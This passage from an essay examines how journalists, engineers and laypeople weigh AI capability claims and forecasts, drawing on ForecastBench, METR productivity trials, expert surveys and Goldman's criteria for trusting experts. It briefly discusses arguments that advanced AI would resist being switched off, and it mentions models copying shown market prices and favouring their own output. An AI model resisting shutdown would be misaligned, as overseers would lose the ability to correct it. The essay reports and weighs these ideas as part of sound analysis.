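Interview studies come a little closer. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 journalists from a range of Chinese news organisations about how they perceive, use and report on AI. *Artificial intelligence as a game-changer or passing tech fad in journalism?* (2025) draws on 20 interviews in one Global South country, mainly about whether journalists adopt AI tools. Interviews with 18 or 20 people can reveal attitudes that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how common any attitude is. A journalist's opinion of transcription software is also weak evidence of her opinion of superintelligence.

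The remaining source is signed essays, in which a few prominent journalists say what they think. These journalists aren't typical of their profession, but their essays set out the disagreement about scepticism more clearly than a survey could.

### Repeating the claim, or dismissing it

Kapoor and Narayanan compiled their list of 18 pitfalls in 2022 from more than 50 articles in the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Most of the pitfalls are ways of passing on hype. Reporters treat company researchers as neutral parties, reuse phrases from press releases, claim more than a study found, give an accuracy figure without explaining how it was calculated, or leave the limitations to the last paragraph. A subtler pitfall is calling whoever explains the limitations a "skeptic", which implies that the problem is the expert's temperament.

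These warnings still hold because they concern how a reporter handles evidence. Others rest on a view of what AI can do, and some of those are now out of date. The first pitfall in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon be able to. Its example is a sentence about AI "starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading". That was a fair complaint about the software of the time, but in 2026 a reporter who followed the rule strictly couldn't describe an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. The checklist also treats comparisons with human skill as misleading, on the grounds that AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook with lesson outlines and assignments, reprints the list, so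 journalism students may be learning all 18 rules as if they were equally durable.

Roose (2025), a technology columnist at the New York Times, broke several of these rules on purpose in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*. He wrote in March 2025 that AI systems had started to surpass humans in fields including mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis. He expected one or more companies to claim artificial general intelligence "very soon", probably in 2026 or 2027. He thought people would argue over whether the claims were true, but that the argument mostly wouldn't matter because "we are losing our monopoly on human-level intelligence".

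*Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment* reproduces a related complaint from Roose's colleague Ezra Klein. After ChatGPT appeared, the media and Congress took the fears of AI safety researchers seriously for a while, but they lost interest as the shock wore off. Klein felt that the researchers had nonetheless been "largely right about the shape of what has come so far". If he is right, coverage followed the novelty of the subject more than the evidence.

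Roose's record is mixed. His claims about coding probably went further than the evidence supported, since METR's trial from about the same time found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He was right about the direction of progress in mathematics, and by August 2026 the forecaster Robert de Neufville could mention in passing that AI solves important open problems. The prediction he put a date on is strange because it concerns what companies will claim, so a press release would be enough to make it come true.

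AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the same essay to argue the opposite. The institute calls today's consumer chatbots "examples of brilliant marketing" that help companies argue that further leaps are near. It also notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can produce $100 billion in profits. That definition is a very good reason to ask what a company means by "artificial general intelligence", though it isn't much evidence about what the systems can do.

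Reporters who distrust company announcements by reflex can become more sceptical than Bayes' rule justifies. If a company would have made the same boast whether or not it was true, the boast gives a reporter no reason to change her mind, just as it gave the legislator none. She should believe the claim less after the announcement only if companies are more likely to announce a result when it is false than when it is true, which is hard to imagine.

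A reporter's more common mistake is probably to stop reading too soon. A company that announces a proof may also release a version that a program can check line by line, and then the company's motives hardly matter. The reporter still has to ask the one mathematician available to her whether the statement the program checked is really the famous conjecture the company claims to have proved.

Readers can get both moods from one newspaper. Five months after Roose's essay, the New York Times sent subscribers *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (Wallace-Wells, 2025), with a subtitle saying that AI "probably won't remake" the world. Two writers may disagree, but a reader who took her view from whichever essay she had read last would have reversed it between March and August, possibly without seeing any new measurements.

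### Reading past a summary

One claim from 2026, made by careful people, shows both mistakes. On 23 February the Forecasting Research Institute published a new round of its expert survey, along with a short post summarising it. The survey asked when AI would beat the scores that superforecasters earned in 2024 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of how accurately AI systems forecast events. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". A reporter could easily write a headline saying that the best human forecasters expect to lose to machines, and sooner than anyone else does.

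Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to businesses and governments, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report "tells a very different story". The post left out a further passage from the report's own summary. Many respondents thought that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitics. Others warned that comparing a human score frozen in 2024 with many attempts by AI systems could make the systems look better than they are.

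Suppose 20 AI systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has an independent 2% chance of scoring better by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. ForecastBench tests several systems every two weeks, so there will be many more chances for a lucky win.

"Very different" is still too strong. The institute's post, whose passage on this point Good Judgment reprints in full, already says that the significance of the achievement "is debated", though it leaves out the reasons. The two documents are also compatible, because a superforecaster can expect AI to pass the mark by 2028 and think that passing it will mean little. The problem is the word "bullish", which presents a forecast about a score as an attitude towards AI.

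Good Judgment would lose business if clients decided that software forecasts as well as its people do, so its article needs the same scrutiny. It says that "many" respondents held the deflating view but gives no count. It quotes one superforecaster who thinks the mark is hard to reach and that the last stretch will be "brutally hard" for AI, which fits poorly with the complaint that an early win would come easily. It also gives superforecasters' lead over the nearest AI system on some questions as "0.40 vs. 0.59". If those are Brier scores, both are worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The company's next article on the subject, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, gives roughly 0.039 and 0.059, so the earlier figures probably had a misplaced decimal point.

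A reporter with another ten minutes could have compared the survey with the test's results. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extends the trend in scores up to October 2025 and projects that LLMs will match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Even the "bullish" group expected slower progress than that trend implies.

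The trend line held up well. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute added that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment also suspected that some systems had copied the prediction-market prices they were shown, as one older model plainly had.

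Dominus (2026), an outside analyst, found in *The copier line* that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested could be shown to beat the market price on market questions after accounting for the number of tests. Those forecasters include the leading AI system and the superforecasters.

Testing people again answers the complaint about a frozen human score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this regularly in a separate contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual AI system.

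In November the blogger Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. So the February headline would have been right about the direction, and its date would, if anything, have been too late. Good Judgment was right that the score covers a limited kind of forecasting. A reporter could have covered both points in one sentence by writing that superforecasters expect AI to pass their 2024 score on one test by 2028, but that many forecasters doubt this would show better judgement about world events.

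Kapoor and Narayanan have a stake in this question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which Alexander published in July, quotes their prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. A clear AI lead in forecasting elections and wars would refute that prediction, but parity with humans would not. They deserve credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

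### The cheapest checks

The easiest check is to open the original document, which in the February case would have turned up the missing passage in minutes. CNN's reporter evidently had the study and an expert who understood it, so having the document helps only if the headline reflects what it says.

Asking what somebody measured takes a little longer and catches more errors. In November 2025 a reader noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 as the experts' own view. The question had asked what share of the panel would later say that this scenario came closest to what happened. The institute corrected both the report and the post, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. A news story based on the first version would still contain the old wording unless the journalist updated it.

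The ForecastBench rankings were also easy to misread. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators took that to mean AI had matched them. But the preliminary board counts only questions drawn from standard data series, such as interest rates and temperatures. By mid-April three of the four models had slipped back, and Good Judgment called the episode noise. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the same board. A reporter who had asked in March what the board measured would have written a modest story that stayed accurate through both changes, while an April story saying the hype had collapsed would have been out of date by July.

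Each article from Angwin's outlet has an "ingredients label" that gives the hypothesis, the sample size and the limitations, including what the reporters still don't know. The label takes a few lines and lets readers see at once when a large claim rests on a small test.

Calling someone with no stake in the claim is the most demanding of these checks, because it depends on that person being available. *Disappointment or hype?* offers some support for making the call. It found that coverage is more positive when vendors speak alone, though more positive coverage isn't necessarily less accurate. Proof News has more practical evidence. In 2024 its reporters put voters' common questions to leading chatbots and had more than two dozen state and local election officials rate the answers. The officials found most of them inaccurate. Angwin says she would probably have accepted many borderline answers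 that the officials rejected. The chatbots have changed a great deal since, but a plausible answer in an unfamiliar field is still hard to judge without help. None of this evidence directly tests whether reporters who make the extra call publish fewer errors.

In some stories, almost everyone has a stake. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, and Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people. De Neufville (2026) describes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* how he dropped the view he had held a year earlier, that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He also discloses that he works with a company that builds AI forecasters. A reporter can still call all three if she tells readers what each of them sells or runs and relies mainly on the points she can check. Good Judgment had an obvious motive for combing through the full report, but the passage it found there is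 still useful.

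## Trying the tools: what technologists learn from their own use

Almost everyone in the dispute over ForecastBench had something to sell or defend. An engineer who wants to know what a coding agent can do can avoid judging that sort of dispute by giving the agent a job and looking at the result. This takes an afternoon and a subscription. The company that makes the agent can't pick his tasks the way it picks which demonstrations to publish, and it probably hasn't trained the agent on his employer's private code. He also learns things that companies rarely put in press releases, such as which mistakes the agent keeps making and how long they take to fix.

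A few hours of use can therefore be better evidence than a week of reading. But personal experience can also be weak evidence, as it was for the parliamentary staffer who judged ChatGPT by its chicken recipes.

### Old versions and unusual tasks

People rarely notice when their impression of AI has gone out of date. In February 2026 the New York Times quoted Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, who thought mathematics was quite safe because he hadn't seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, repeated the remark without disputing it, but the blogger added that a few months earlier he would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem, and that this was no longer true. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) could report in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI produces a decent mathematical result within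 an hour, with little or no human help. Hairer may well have described accurately what he had seen, but anyone who still relied on his remark in October would have been badly wrong.

Even people who use AI every day can be behind on what it can do if they use only chatbots, because they haven't seen an agent spend an hour working through a folder of data. More than 80% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in early 2026 had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to Anthropic figures in PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026).

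A person's own tasks may also be unusual. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into an index, which has versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a programmer who each tried both models could recommend different ones.

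Technologists can reach very different verdicts on the same model when they try it on different work. Latent Space, a publication for people who build with AI, got early access to GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of. They concluded that it was one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Epoch tried the model on its own office work, which includes graphic design and planning research, and gave it an average score of 65%. Both verdicts may be sound, because these models have been trained most on software, where it is also easiest to check whether something works.

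Casual testers also tend to see a model at its best. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, began by asking the model for the most impressive thing it could make for his readers, and he judged the resulting video about as good as a human expert's. That is a fair way to look for the upper limit, but it lets the model choose the task. Mollick thinks AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many jobs. A quick trial will probably miss these gaps, which he thinks are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

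### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

People find it even harder to judge how much a tool has helped them. An engineer who finishes a job in 80 minutes with AI doesn't know how long the same job would have taken without it, so he compares the 80 minutes with a guess.

For METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because developers listed the tasks before the toss, they could not save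 the easy ones for AI.

The developers earned $150 an hour. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported their own times. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

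| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on working time | A job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before the work | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the work | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

After months of experience, the developers had changed their estimate by only four points and still had the direction of the effect wrong. They could, however, tell a long job from a short one, since their forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

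Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they already knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. It was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial was too small to test each cause properly. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, but the trial doesn't establish that this is why they misjudged their speed.

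The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, and it did not apply to all programmers, even in 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial at Google, in which 96 engineers were given the same task, and found that AI cut the time by about 21%. Paradis and colleagues warned that their result might not carry over to other tools or later dates, and Becker and colleagues gave a similar warning about theirs.

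### What has changed since the slowdown

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back jobs they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without it. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. AI would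 probably have helped most with the missing people and jobs, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the trial found.

Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* that online posts soon turned this into an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure came from ten people. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), puts the speed-up at 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot. If that result is right, developers have some idea of where AI helps them, even when they misjudge how much.

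Later evidence points to bigger gains. METR (2026) studied transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026, and estimated that the agent made the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster. That is a rough upper limit on the real benefit, because people give an agent the jobs it does well. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, and estimated that on a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than an experienced developer could in 24 hours without AI. AI models supplied the estimates of how long the work would have taken, so they deserve some caution, but the 19% slowdown is no longer a sound estimate of the effect of current tools.

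Developers may have kept misjudging AI's effect on their work even after it stopped slowing them down. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work showed only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase. Speed can rise more than value because people take on less important tasks when AI makes them quick to do. For example, a researcher may build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would once have taken her two days, but she might never have made it without AI.

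Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. For similar reasons, METR (2026) gave little weight to an internal staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risks of its models.

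On the other hand, the only study METR knew of that had both asked people how much AI helped them and measured the effect was its own trial of 16 developers. The evidence that people overrate their tools in 2026 is therefore limited. The engineer can reasonably trust his sense that the agent is good at writing tests and bad at working on his company's billing system, and be more suspicious of his feeling that it has doubled his output.

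### Technical skill and the risk arguments

These trials don't help the engineer when his relatives ask whether AI will kill everyone. They ask him because he knows more about AI than they do, and they may assume he also knows the arguments about extinction. Many people with more AI expertise than he has don't know those arguments well.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Nearly half (47%) said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, the share was 23%. For instrumental convergence it was 21%. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence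 or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.)

But the survey tested vocabulary, and people can know an argument without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Specialists often don't know each other's terms either. 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning. The respondents most worried about AI were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms.

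Field also asked about common objections to worrying about AI:

- 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks.
- 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.
- 37% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own.
- 35% said that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly.

These objections were more common among experts who were less familiar with AI safety research. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. The relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the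 variation in that view. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, who learn these terms as part of their job.

In a small experiment within the survey, each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Only 87 people were still answering by then, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that sceptical experts would change their minds if somebody explained the argument to them.

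Even so, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many must have thought a danger could be both exaggerated and worth attention.

### One worry or one number

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that AI researchers hardly think about extinction. Of the 4,260 researchers surveyed, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

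Yet AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The two results are compatible because naming a main worry is different from estimating a probability. Suppose 1,000 researchers all put extinction at 5% and think a flood of AI-made misinformation is almost certain. They might all name misinformation as their main worry, and then no answer to the open question would put extinction first. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at only 1% may still name it first because so many people would die.

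People answer an open question with what is already on their minds, while a probability question raises the subject for them and requires a number even from those who have never thought about it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as though they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair complaint, since building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting catastrophes. But the researchers' answers to the open question don't show that they think the risk is negligible, because they weren't asked how large it was.

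The 3.4% also depends on how the answers were sorted. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. All four together make up no more than about 10%, so worries of this kind were a minority concern however they are counted. However, 51% of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, which fits awkwardly with O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

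O'Donovan and colleagues compared some of the researchers' answers with earlier surveys of the British public. Among the researchers, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries.

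The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers it surveyed answered in June and July 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. A reporter could accurately write that in mid-2024 about 3% of AI researchers named extinction or something like it as their biggest worry. Writing that "only 3% of AI researchers fear extinction" would be wrong, because it presents the 2024 answers as current and ignores researchers who may fear extinction but worry more about something else.

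### Mathematicians change their plans

Technical people can change their minds within weeks once AI becomes good at their own work. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected getting an academic post to become harder.

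Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October and before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. They were reacting to the summer's results, so a survey today might well find a stronger reaction.

The sample probably exaggerates the mood, though. The survey started as a questionnaire for the authors' own department at MIT and then spread from one university to another, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Anxious people have more reason to fill in such a form and pass it on. The 70% combines small falls with large ones, and it relies on people remembering how they felt a couple of months earlier.

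The change in the mathematicians' views looks reasonable. It went in one direction and followed strong evidence. Mathematicians are unusually well placed to judge that evidence because they can read the proofs. But their belief was about jobs, and proofs alone can't settle that. Universities might hire fewer mathematicians, or they might hire them to teach and to make sense of what AI produces.

People's opinions of a tool also depend on how it may affect them. 凤凰网 reports that more than half of the respondents who used AI in their research said they disliked using it, but about 17% of the whole sample were paying $200 a month for OpenAI's top subscription. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), whose career is well established, calls AI a fantastic tool for him personally "at this stage in my career". He has used it to prove theorems,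 prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. A worried graduate student may agree with him about what AI can do.

### Setting a fair test

Engineers can avoid many of these mistakes by deciding how to test AI before they start. Epoch's test of AI on its own staff's work is a good example. In October 2026, Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from that work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, it published results for newer models.

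A technologist should start with the strongest current model, in the form people use for real work. For a programmer, that means an agent with access to the files, tools and background that a new colleague would get. Pasting ten lines into a free chatbot doesn't show an engineer what such an agent can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that its tasks require models to gather context and use tools, which standard tests often leave out.

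He should also choose the tasks before he sees any results, for example by taking the last ten jobs he finished, including the dull ones. If he picks jobs as he goes, he will tend to pick ones that make the agent look good or bad, depending on his mood, much as the developers in METR's study held back the jobs they wanted AI for.

The tester should then write down what counts as success. Epoch held the models to the standard it expects of its employees. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the detailed criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. A score of 65% looks far better than no tasks out of 11, so a tester who hasn't chosen a measure in advance can pick whichever suits him. People should mark the work, preferably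 without knowing who did it, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

The engineer should repeat the test about every three months, using some of the same tasks and more than one company's model. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. By October the leading models averaged 65% on a wider set of tasks. In November GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If Epoch's tasks and marking stayed the same, someone who tested only OpenAI's models would have concluded that progress had stopped.

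Small changes in a ten-task test don't mean much. Suppose the agent completes six tasks in September and eight in December. If its true success rate were still 60%, it would complete eight or more about 17% of the time by luck. A score of exactly eight is 2.5 times as likely if the true rate has risen to 80% as if it is still 60%. The engineer should therefore be somewhat more confident that the agent has improved, but one good round doesn't prove a large improvement.

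To find out whether AI saves him time, a developer would have to toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, then log how long the task took, much as in METR's study. METR's 246 tasks gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, and 20 similar tasks would give one about three and a half times as wide. Unless the effect is very large, he will learn more by recording which tasks the agent finishes to his standard.

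## Choosing whose forecasts to trust

An engineer can test today's coding agents on ten of his own jobs, but for next year's AI he has to rely on somebody's forecast, and forecasters disagree badly. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected predictions by company heads, including one from January 2025 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026 the median expert on the institute's own panel thought it would take until 2050 for most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they agree on it this century. The two predictions describe slightly different things, but the difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 20 years.

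Outsiders can't settle this by checking the experts' reasons, because checking them properly would take years of training. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Some people give up instead, and the Reuters Institute (2026), in a paper for journalists, uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no source of knowledge deserves trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looked for something in between. He argued that a novice who can't judge a claim may still be able to learn something about the people who make it, and he proposed five things to look at:

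- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree
- the experts' credentials
- interests and biases that might distort their views
- how often they have been right before

### Arguments, credentials and interests

An outsider can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, so he can rarely accept the conclusion based on the argument itself. But he can watch how experts dispute it. If one expert has a reply to every point and her opponent has none, that is some evidence that she knows more, even if the outsider can't tell whether her replies are correct. Goldman admits that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

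Arguments about AI catastrophe are especially likely to mislead people in this way because they mostly use ordinary words. Few people in the audience at Harvard would have felt able to judge a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone there could follow a sentence about machines that pursue their own goals, and could easily mistake understanding it for being able to check it. Whether the sentence is true depends on how training shapes an AI system's behaviour, which is also a technical question.

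A listener can at least notice whether a speaker has an answer to the other side's main objection. For example, someone who says people can always switch off a dangerous system should have a response to the argument that a system with almost any goal would try to stay on. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% should be able to explain why most superforecasters who spent months on the question put it below 1%.

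Credentials are judgements by other experts, so they are only as reliable as those experts. In AI they also tend to show the wrong skill, since a professorship shows that someone can do research, not that they can forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings. Only 32 of them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The disagreement is between individuals, and their job titles hardly predict which side they take, so a reporter who calls an economist to balance a computer scientist may not get an opposing view.

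Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how financial interests can bias experts. Of the studies funded by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He says that if only one of two rival experts has such an interest, and they are otherwise equally credible, an outsider should trust the other one.

AI forecasters without a vested interest are hard to find. Predicting fast progress helps companies raise money, predicting danger helps safety groups do the same, and a professor who called AI a fad in 2023 has a reputation to protect. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was a more serious problem than financial interest, because an outsider who asks for a second opinion will hear the same mistake again.

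A forecaster's interests are also a poor guide to whether the forecast will prove wrong. In December 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That didn't happen, and even in November 2026 no model reached Epoch's employee standard on a single task. Anthropic had just as strong a commercial interest when it predicted in March 2025 that AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. That now looks about right for mathematics. An interest is a good reason to check a forecast, but a reporter who rejects every forecast from an interested party will reject some accurate ones.

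### Ten experts who copy one another

Counting how many people agree seems the easiest of the five tests, but how much weight each person's agreement deserves depends on how they came to agree. That weight can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the legislator gives a 10% chance to some claim about AI, and an expert endorses it. He thinks experts like her endorse 60% of such claims that are true and 30% of those that are false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so his odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, or 18%. If nine more such experts reach the same conclusion independently, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and he should be more than 99% sure. But if the other nine repeat whatever the first one says, they would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong. Their endorsements each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so he should stay at 18%.

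Goldman gives the general rule. For two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio is

Learning that X and Y both believe a claim should multiply the odds that it is true by [P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X does, and it is false)].

The second bracket contains everything that Y adds. It equals 1 whenever Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement then adds nothing, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time.

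Most real experts fall somewhere between copying one another and reaching conclusions separately. Suppose the nine others read the first expert's reasons and look for flaws. Each would agree 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false, so each agreement contributes a ratio of 1.33. If their checks are independent, all ten experts together give a ratio of about 27, and the legislator should be at 75%, which is far above 18% but still well short of near-certainty.

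Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that copied opinions sometimes do add weight. If a follower carefully compared several leaders before choosing one, her choice gives outsiders some evidence that the leader is reliable, even if she now repeats everything the leader says. For AI, this would mean asking why people defer to a particular researcher. Their deference is better evidence of his reliability if they chose him because he forecast the last three years correctly than if they chose him because he is famous.

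When AI forecasters share sources, their forecasts aren't independent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the contest behind the 38 scored questions in the first section. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives AI risk unusual attention, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, according to the comments under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts may have gone to the meetups because they already judged the risk to be high, or picked up their estimates there. In either case, a reader shouldn't count 50 worried experts as 50 separate investigations. The same applies to superforecasters who dismissed AI because they had all read about the same decades of broken promises.

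Agreement between methods deserves the same suspicion. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence, and they argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal. It probably does, but less than if the methods were fully independent, because the people who answer the surveys also read about the markets and the models.

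### Four months of argument

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether she was right. Someone who gets many such predictions right must know something, and an outsider can establish this without understanding how she makes them.

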